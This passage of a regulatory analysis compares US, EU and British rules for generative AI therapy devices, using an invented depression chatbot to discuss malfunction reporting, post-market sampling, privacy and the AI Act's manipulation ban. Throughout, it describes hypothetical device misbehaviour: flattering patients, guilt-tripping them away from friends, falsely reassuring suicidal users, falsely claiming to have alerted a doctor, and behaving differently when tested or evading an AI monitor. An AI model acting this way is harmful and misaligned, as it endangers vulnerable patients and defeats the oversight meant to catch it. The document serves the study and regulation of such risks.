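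Whether an incident counts as a malfunction also depends on how the limit is worded. A disposition claim usually gives a rate, but a malfunction report usually describes an event. If the specification allows flattery in 1 of 200 conversations, one flattering reply doesn't breach it, and the manufacturer can detect a breach only by counting. For more dangerous behavior, the specification could prohibit every instance, so that a single transcript could establish a malfunction. It could say, for example, that "the device does not discourage a patient from contacting the prescriber or emergency services."

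### When the manufacturer has to report it

A manufacturer has to report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, even as only one of several causes. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to presume that the malfunction will happen again, so a manufacturer can't use the rarity of dangerous replies as a reason not to report one. It has to consider what a repeat could do, and the FDA treats the malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury is "not remote".

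An injury counts as a "serious injury" only if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. A suicide attempt could qualify, but loneliness, a lost job or an unnecessary prescription renewal generally wouldn't. The table applies these rules to five invented cases.

| What happened | Malfunction? | Reportable? |
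| --- | --- | --- |
| The device praises a plan to withdraw, and its overall rate is within the specified limit | No | No, unless serious injury may have resulted |
| The rate of such praise rises to twice the limit | Yes | Depends on whether serious injury is a remote possibility |
| The device makes a patient feel guilty about leaving, which the specification prohibits | Yes | Probably not |
| The device tells a suicidal patient not to call anyone, which the specification prohibits, and a relative intervenes in time | Yes | Yes |
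| A patient attempts suicide after a falsely reassuring conversation, and no specification covers reassurance | Arguable | Yes, if the device may have contributed |

In the last case the manufacturer must report whether or not the device malfunctioned, because the duty also covers deaths and serious injuries that a device "may have caused or contributed to". The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report. According to the eCFR, it has five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

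Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA also presumes that the manufacturer must report further cases. The presumption can end after two years without another death or serious injury, or sooner if the manufacturer has good data and the FDA grants an exemption. Suppose a model flatters users in 0.5% of 100,000 conversations a month, which is above the specified limit, and the flattery contributes to one suicide attempt. If the FDA treated every flattering conversation as the same malfunction, the manufacturer would have to file 500 reports a month. The FDA already receives more than two million reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, so monthly counts with a few full transcripts would probably be more useful. The FDA can approve alternative forms of reporting, and the manufacturer would benefit from requesting one before it needs it.

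### Who would notice

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment facilities have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Physicians' offices and patients don't have to. A psychiatrist in private practice who prescribed the depression device could report a problem voluntarily, but the manufacturer might be the only party legally required to report it.

The patient may not realize anything is wrong. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the message that kept people chatting longest made them no more inclined to complain than a neutral goodbye did. Users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days, but there were hundreds of millions of them. A few thousand patients using a prescription app alone at home are much less likely to spot a pattern.

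Medical Device Network reports that researchers at a German digital health center and the University of Oxford have proposed building mandatory feedback tools into the interfaces of AI health products. These tools would help identify errors that patients can see, but their results could be misleading about flattery, because patients may rate the most flattering replies highest.

Relatives may notice more. A sister whose calls go unanswered might write to the company, and her letter would count as reporting information because eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* covers information "from any source". The FDA's guidance describes a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges, among other things, a deficiency in a device's safety, effectiveness or performance. A patient might complain to the device itself by typing, "You told me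 not to worry, and I ended up in the hospital." Besides replying with sympathy, the software should forward that message to the staff who handle complaints.

The manufacturer also holds the best evidence, the conversation logs. But under Part 803 a company becomes aware of an event when one of its employees does, so the 30-day reporting period may not start if a program flags a transcript but no employee opens it. A company that reads fewer logs could have fewer events to report. The FDA could remove this advantage by requiring a minimum amount of review and a deadline for a person to read each transcript flagged as serious.

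### Methods of monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The American Hospital Association argued that gaps remain in monitoring devices after deployment, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The August 2026 discussion paper went further and outlined three methods, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes:

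- periodic re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer repeats tests against thresholds set in advance
- periodic review by clinicians of a sample of real inputs and outputs
- monitoring for drift, meaning a decline in performance because the patients, the data or the model have changed

Rerunning benchmarks is the cheapest way to catch a supplier that changes a model without notice. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA that manufacturers do this every night. But the device may still detect that it is being tested, and prepared cases won't reveal that patients have started using it differently.

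Having clinicians read real conversations avoids both problems. Comparing their findings with the fixed test results can also help show why flattery has increased. If it rises in real conversations but not on the fixed test, the patients or their conversations have probably changed. If it rises in both, the manufacturer should suspect the model or its settings.

A manufacturer can monitor drift with simple measures that don't require anyone to read conversations. For the depression device, these could include how long conversations continue after a patient says good night, or how often the device recommends calling the prescriber. A sudden change would help the manufacturer decide where to look, though it might have an innocent cause, such as more patients feeling worse in winter.

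The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", AI systems that watch other AI systems, could do some of the monitoring. Limbic's voice therapy product, Unpacked, already has something similar. According to Innolitics, the software checks each patient message, checks each draft reply before the patient hears it, and alerts a supervising clinician to safety concerns in real time. A supervisory agent could prevent harmful incidents as well as count them, but it has the same weaknesses as any other LLM judge.

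The FDA hasn't settled who should monitor devices after they go on sale. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. For a device used at home, the prescriber is the obvious partner, but a doctor who sees the patient once every three months can't do much of the monitoring.

Existing quality rules don't clearly require any of this. Lenz points out that the rules call for verification after release when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's behavior may drift without a design change.

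### What a sample can detect

Suppose the depression device flatters patients in 0.2% of conversations, and an unnoticed change doubles the rate to 0.4%. Clinicians review a random sample each month. To detect the increase 80% of the time, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With p₀ = 0.002 and p₁ = 0.004, n is about 4,000 conversations. Reviewers would expect to find 8 flattering conversations in that sample at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. If the manufacturer investigates whenever they find 13 or more, it will catch the doubling in 81% of months and get a false alarm in 6% of months when the rate hasn't changed. Over a year with no real change, it would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

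Reviewing 4,000 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 670 hours, or roughly a month's work for four clinicians. A company that reviewed only 500 a month would need eight months. If patients held 100,000 conversations a month, the increase would cause 1,600 more flattering conversations in that time. In the earlier invented example, one in 30 such conversations led a patient to abandon treatment, so about 53 patients would abandon it before the company had enough data.

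The size of the change makes a large difference:

| Change in the rate | Conversations needed for about 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2% to 2% | 150 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a sudden large change, which the one in GPT-4o probably was, but poor at catching small changes in rare behavior.

An overall doubling can also come from a much larger change for a few people. If 2% of conversations are with easily influenced patients, and the device begins flattering those patients in about 10% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. Reviewers would need thousands of conversations from all patients to detect that rise, but 20 from the easily influenced group would give them an 88% chance of finding at least one case. They would have to know which patients these are. They could start with those who mention being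 alone, talk to the device late at night, or use it far more than others do.

A supervisory program could read all 100,000 conversations, and clinicians could check only the ones it flags. If it catches 80% of flattery, they would confirm 160 cases in a month at the old rate and 320 at the new one, and would see the rise within a week or two. But whatever made the device more flattering might also have made its flattery subtler. If the program's catch rate fell to 40% as the true rate doubled, clinicians would still confirm 160 cases and conclude that nothing had changed. They therefore still need to read a random sample of the conversations the program doesn't flag.

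### The privacy cost

These conversations may include affairs, drug use, abuse and thoughts of suicide. Reviewing 4,000 of 100,000 conversations a month sounds modest, but a patient who has 36 conversations over 12 weeks faces a 4% chance each time. The chance that a stranger reads at least one is

1 − 0.96³⁶ ≈ 77%

Reviewers could instead sample patients and read all of their conversations for the month. At 12 conversations each, about 333 patients would supply the 4,000, and reviewers would read nothing from the other 96% of patients. Reviewers could also see patterns across sessions, such as a device that raises more problems as a renewal date approaches. But the sampled patients would lose much more privacy, and the sample would provide less statistical information because one patient's conversations resemble each other.

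Removing names from the logs protects privacy only a little, since a detailed account of a divorce or a workplace dispute can still identify someone. If those details were removed too, reviewers couldn't judge whether it was reasonable to praise a user for quitting a job. A supervisory program would reduce the number of people who read the logs, but it might send the logs to another company's model, and clinicians would still have to read what it flagged.

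Letting patients refuse to have their conversations read would respect their wishes but could bias the results. Suppose 30% refuse, and the device flatters them in 0.6% of their conversations and other patients in 0.2%. The true rate is 0.32%, but reviewers would find 0.2%. Patients who have no choice might hide things from the device, including suicidal thoughts, which are the most important for it to recognize. A reasonable compromise would be to tell patients plainly before they start that clinicians may read some conversations, limit the readers to independent clinicians bound by confidentiality, and let patients exclude a particular conversation unless the software has flagged it as dangerous. The manufacturer could then track how many conversations patients exclude, and treat a rise as a warning that its sample is becoming less reliable.

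### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device closely after sale. Covington reads the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence. If so, the FDA would still need reasonable assurance before sale, and the question is how much uncertainty "reasonable assurance" allows when monitoring can limit harm.

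Innolitics makes the strongest case for the trade, though it has an interest, since it helps companies prepare submissions. A study before sale measures one version in one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the version in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. A rare harm that a trial of 200 patients would probably miss might show up among 100,000 users. Monitoring also tracks the device in actual use, so the manufacturer doesn't have to wonder whether it behaves well only in tests. If a problem appears, the manufacturer can restore an earlier version of the software within a day, which isn't possible with a heart valve.

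The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the company collects the evidence. The evidence may also never arrive. By Lunde's count, companies have tested hardly any AI devices for effects on patient outcomes, which suggests that manufacturers seldom produce evidence after sale that regulators didn't require before it. Even required reports can be late. The trade publication Medtech Insight cites a study in which nearly 30% of device adverse event reports missed their deadline. Monitoring also has no control group, so it can show that a device flatters patients but not that it relieves their depression.

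The agency may not have the capacity to check what companies send. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a policy group, cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf's view that the agency can't oversee AI after sale on its own. The group supports additional inspections after deployment, but only for AI devices that are unpredictable and carry a medium to high risk of harm. A conversational treatment for depression would probably meet both conditions.

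The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows it to authorize a device when some questions about effectiveness remain, if data collected after the device goes on sale could answer them. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. The reluctance is understandable, because refusing a device that lacks evidence is much easier than withdrawing one that patients depend on.

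The trade makes most sense for behavior that shows up quickly in the logs and does limited harm before the manufacturer can fix it, such as mild flattery. It doesn't suit false reassurance of suicidal patients, because the first failure could be fatal, or effectiveness, because monitoring can't establish it.

The FDA could also limit the number of patients at first. Suppose testing before sale shows only that flattery occurs in at most 0.5% of conversations. If 500 patients each have 12 conversations in the first month, the device would flatter in at most about 30 of 6,000 conversations, and on the earlier assumption at most about one patient would abandon treatment. In an unrestricted launch with 100,000 conversations, up to about 17 patients would abandon treatment. If clinicians read 3,000 independent conversations from the first month and find no flattery, the upper bound falls to 0.1%,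 and the FDA would have grounds to allow a wider release.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that selected manufacturers can offer unauthorized devices through ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. The agency began taking statements of interest in January 2026 and expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

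In July, the FDA named the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom as the first participant (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). The second was Cadence, whose software proposes changes in blood pressure treatment for a clinician to accept or reject, according to Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO*. Limbic's Unpacked is closer to the depression device. Innolitics reports that Medicare patients with depression have been able to use Unpacked since late August.

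Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a summary of reporting by the health news site STAT, describes the policy as letting medical AI reach patients before its makers prove it safe. This is accurate about authorization but omits the conditions for taking part. The FDA asks applicants for data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to benefit patients. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and patients must use it alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The depression device, which patients would use unsupervised, would probably not qualify. The FDA also expects participants to use the data they collect to apply for authorization eventually.

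The FDA may choose not to enforce some of the rules that protect research subjects, including those on informed consent and ethics review boards. The agency decides this separately for each device. It would have good reason to enforce the consent rules for a product that holds therapy conversations.

The pilot's value for testing claims about behavior depends on what those data include. The FDA suggests that participants propose goals for patient outcomes and report regularly, perhaps every six months, on matters such as adverse events and new risks. It doesn't mention rates of flattery, false reassurance or pressure. The agency could ask Limbic to have independent clinicians grade a random sample of calls for each report. If they graded 300 calls from different patients and found no false reassurance, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1%. That is too high for a dangerous behavior,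 but the evidence would come from real patients, and the bound would tighten with each report if the device stayed the same.

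## European and British rules on the same claims

FDA permission doesn't let a manufacturer sell the depression device in the European Union. The main EU law is the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), and no single agency applies it. The manufacturer declares that its device meets the requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first check the evidence and issue a certificate. Notified bodies are independent organizations, many of them private companies, designated by national authorities. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

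The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation. Britain left the EU before either law applied and is now rewriting its own rules.

### Which class the device belongs to

The regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that no specific rule covers is in class I.

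In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, issued guidance that includes software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic findings as an example of class III. The depression device's manufacturer might argue that it belongs in class I because it delivers the therapy itself and doesn't inform anyone's decisions, but the MDCG's example suggests a higher class.

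A device's class determines whether anyone outside the company has to see the evidence about behavior. In class I, the manufacturer normally certifies the device itself, so no outsider has to read the test conversations before sale. The AI Act's main duties would probably not apply either. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the Act, and class I software usually doesn't need one.

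### Where a disposition claim fits in device law

Annex I of the regulation lists the general safety and performance requirements. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. These requirements resemble the American standard of reasonable assurance, but the manufacturer must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

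Suppose the depression device flatters patients in 1 of 200 conversations, which harms six of 1,000 patients on the earlier invented figures, and that its benefits clearly outweigh this harm. The manufacturer would still have to cut the rate to 1 in 1,000 if it could do so without weakening the therapy. That would lower the number harmed to about one patient in 1,000. A manufacturer that never measured flattery would have trouble showing that it had reduced the risk.

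Annex I also requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. A language model that draws its words at random doesn't repeat its wording. A notified body could reasonably ask instead for a disposition claim about repeatable conduct, such as that the model advises a worsening patient to call her doctor however she phrases the question.

Article 61 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data and justifies how much evidence the device needs. A low rate of flattery would belong with the evidence on risks and side effects rather than count as a clinical benefit, which the regulation defines by outcomes that matter to patients. Ideally, graded transcripts from a trial would support the claim. The manufacturer can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent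 device, but the comparison includes software algorithms, so two therapy apps built on different foundation models would probably not be equivalent.

The notified body can examine evidence about flattery, ask for more tests, attach conditions to the certificate or refuse it. But one notified body might accept a limit of 1 in 200 while another insisted on 1 in 1,000, and the manufacturer can choose between them before applying. The EU's nearest equivalent to an American special control is a common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing or inadequate. A common specification for conversational devices could define flattery and false reassurance for every notified body.

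Article 7 bans misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance in labeling, instructions and advertising. A company breaks the rule if it misleads people by:

- ascribing functions or properties to the device that it lacks
- creating a false impression about treatment, diagnosis or what the device can do
- failing to inform the user or patient of a likely risk
- suggesting uses outside the intended purpose

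An "honest" label that could misbrand a device in the US could also break the first two rules. It could break the third as well if the company knew the model flattered users and didn't disclose it. As in the US, a company can avoid the problem in Europe by making no claim about the model's behavior, but it must still disclose likely risks.

It is less clear whether Article 7 covers messages the device itself sends to patients. If the software sends a patient in crisis a false message that it has alerted her doctor, the message ascribes to the device a function it lacks. The company could reply that a chat message is the product's output, not part of its labeling or advertising. The message seems better read as a claim, because the patient relies on it as she would on the instructions.

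### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, the bans on harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025. They apply regardless of a device's risk class.

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only if every element in this table is present. The second column applies each element to the hypothetical device that made a patient feel guilty about seeing a friend.

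| Element | The device that kept a patient from his friend |
| --- | --- |
| A company sells an AI system or puts it into service, or someone uses it | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Arguable, since the guilt trip was in plain view |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since he knew what he was giving up |
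| The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made | Yes, he cancels |
| The result is significant harm, or such harm is reasonably likely | Probably not from one evening, but possibly from months of isolation |

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The aim or effect must again be to materially distort behavior, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. An authority doesn't have to prove that the system used a deceptive technique or impaired anyone's ability to decide. But the ban covers only the listed vulnerabilities. Long-term depression may count as a disability, but a patient who is only lonely or easily influenced may not be covered. The ban might not protect everyone targeted by a model like the one Williams and colleagues studied.

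The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the Commission's non-binding interpretation of both bans. They say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback, without anyone intending it. On that reading, a company that trained its device on session length couldn't escape the ban just by showing that it meant well.

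The Act's introductory text makes a partial exception for medical treatment. Under Recital 29, the bans should not affect lawful practices such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, provided they follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, even though quitting is unpleasant. But a chatbot that offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities could fall under the ban if it exploited their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

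The exception would probably cover paradoxical intention, the insomnia technique, if the patient had consented to it. It shouldn't cover the guilt trip, because no accepted treatment for depression requires keeping a patient from his friends. Cases between these two will be harder to judge, because medical standards developed around human therapists, who don't talk to the same patient every night.

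### Proving a violation and proving good behavior

To enforce the ban, an authority has to prove that the company broke the law, whereas under device law the manufacturer has to prove before sale that its device behaves acceptably. Suppose independent graders read 300 unrelated conversations and find no manipulation. The authority would have no case, but the manufacturer wouldn't have proved that the rate of manipulation is below 1 in 200. That would take about 600 conversations with no manipulation found.

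The ban also does little about mild harm. A company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it has good reason to avoid blatant manipulation. But it doesn't have to measure anything to comply, and many guilt trips won't cause significant harm that an authority can prove.

The ban has two advantages, however. It covers companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, which a patient might turn to when a carefully tested device questions his plans. Unlike device law, it also doesn't require the authority to weigh the harm to manipulated patients against the benefit to everyone else. Benefits can still matter indirectly, as in the smoking example, where they affected whether the harm was significant.

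### The duties for high-risk AI

For high-risk devices, the AI Act adds duties that do require measurement. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance, which serve as acceptance criteria. Manufacturers must also consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

The same article covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The FDA would have a weak basis for objecting to the lie that kept a hypothetical patient in treatment until he recovered. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free and informed consent in medicine, so a European reviewer could count the lie as a harm.

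Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. It requires the manufacturer to state the device's accuracy in the instructions and to make the device as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its interaction with people. A device that drops correct advice as soon as a patient objects is arguably not robust in this sense. But the Act doesn't mention sycophancy, so until a technical standard settles the question, each reviewer would have to decide whether it counts as a lack of robustness.

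Under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation doesn't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. This rule resembles the American change control plan. Under device law, however, the notified body may still have to approve the change if it could affect safety or performance.

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, published non-binding joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. According to NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), high-risk devices must comply with both laws, but manufacturers can build the AI Act's duties into their existing device processes. One risk file could therefore cover how flattery might harm a patient's health and how deception might violate their rights.

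### Surveillance after sale

As written, European law is stricter than American law about devices already on sale. Every manufacturer must actively collect and analyze data on its device, without waiting for an order like those the FDA can issue under section 522. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

Manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety. Any undesirable side effect can count as an incident, so flattery could qualify even if the manufacturer had never written a limit on it. If the rate of flattery doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% of conversations, the increase could be reportable even if no single reply was. The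 manufacturer's surveillance plan has to explain how it will detect such an increase, and the manufacturer would still have to read about 4,000 conversations a month to detect it reliably.

The AI Act has its own rules on monitoring and incident reporting. For medical devices, it requires manufacturers to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health. A manufacturer might therefore have to report a deception that did not harm a patient's health.

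### The Digital Omnibus and the device-law reform

The high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Under the original Act they would have applied from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone this date to August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments postpone some of the Act's obligations and that Parliament gave them final approval on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, had also approved them by the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

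The amendments kept the bans on manipulation and exploitation. They also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that create nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. The delay is a setback for evidence about behavior, because it gives device makers less reason to define thresholds for it now.

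A separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could matter more. It would move medical devices to a list of products to which the high-risk duties don't apply directly, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements through device law. This is similar to how the Omnibus removed overlapping rules for machinery. The proposal would also let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a change control plan in advance.

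Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before the reform can become law. If they move medical devices to the other list, they should keep the duty to consider fundamental rights. Without that duty, a European reviewer would have little more basis than the FDA has for objecting to a lie that helps a patient recover.

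### Britain's plans

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the British regulator. In Great Britain it applies 2002 regulations derived from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Britain has no general counterpart to the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body. The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found manufacturers have placed many AI products in class I on their own declaration, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. Some of these products may need more oversight before use. The Commission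 also wants manufacturers to be able to report declining performance, and it wants fines for those that break the law.

Its best-known proposal is staged authorization, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorization if it proved safe in real use. This would suit disposition claims because real patients would supply the test conversations.

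It would also take a lot of clinicians' time. Suppose 20 clinics each supervise 50 patients on the depression device, and clinicians read all 36 conversations that each patient has over 12 weeks. At ten minutes a conversation, each clinic would spend 25 hours a week reading. If the clinicians found no patient whom the device had falsely reassured, the upper bound on the rate of false reassurance would be about 3 patients in 1,000. That might justify a wider release with continued monitoring, but not an end to supervision.

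Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, said that generative AI "can behave differently in different circumstances", so regulators can't rely on a single approval. This is also a good reason to test behavior under different pressures before sale, though the Commission emphasized monitoring afterward more. In workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the participants' top priority for regulation, but an accurate device can still manipulate patients.

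One of the National Commission's less prominent recommendations might help. The Commission wants the MHRA to guide manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use and respond to a device in practice, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. The guidance would apply to design and testing, so it could include how patients respond to praise, guilt-tripping or a reluctant goodbye from a device.

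MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6. The MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and to consulting on their classification in 2027. The government will publish a full timetable by spring 2027. It has promised only to explore staged authorization.

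### The AI Airlock

The MHRA already tests regulatory ideas in the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which developers work with regulators and healthcare organizations on problems that existing rules don't handle well. The pilot included two generative tools. One, from Philips, drafted the concluding section of radiology reports, and the other, SmartGuideline, answered clinicians' questions from national guidelines. In both cases the software's output went to a professional rather than directly to a patient. Work on such tools can help regulators deal with facts that software invents or omits, but it can't show much about how software influences a patient who uses it alone.

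The third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, focuses on monitoring devices after sale. The MHRA planned to select the first developers in November. A conversational product would be a useful candidate, because the MHRA could compare what it learns about the same conversations from clinicians, an LLM judge and patients' complaints.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
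| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal test | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to an earlier device | General safety and performance requirements, with risks reduced as far as possible | Essential requirements from older EU law |
| Place for a disposition claim | Risk file, case for effectiveness, special controls, label | Risk file, clinical evaluation, label; later, possibly AI Act thresholds | Risk file, clinical evaluation, label; possibly staged authorization |
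| Change control | Plan that the FDA authorizes in advance | Notified body approves significant changes; reform would add advance plans | New approach due in draft by December 2026 |
| Duties after sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; surveillance if the FDA orders it | Active surveillance of every device; reports of serious incidents and trends | Active surveillance since June 2025; more monitoring planned |

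A manufacturer could use most of the same test conversations in all three systems but would have to present them differently. An American reviewer would ask whether the remaining flattery is acceptable given the benefits. A European reviewer would also ask why the manufacturer hadn't reduced it further.

British patients may depend heavily on how the FDA handles these claims. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) describes the MHRA's plans to rely more on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, which would spare companies from repeating tests. But if the FDA authorized a device without checking whether it flatters or pressures patients, the MHRA would have to ask for that evidence itself or let the device into Britain without it.
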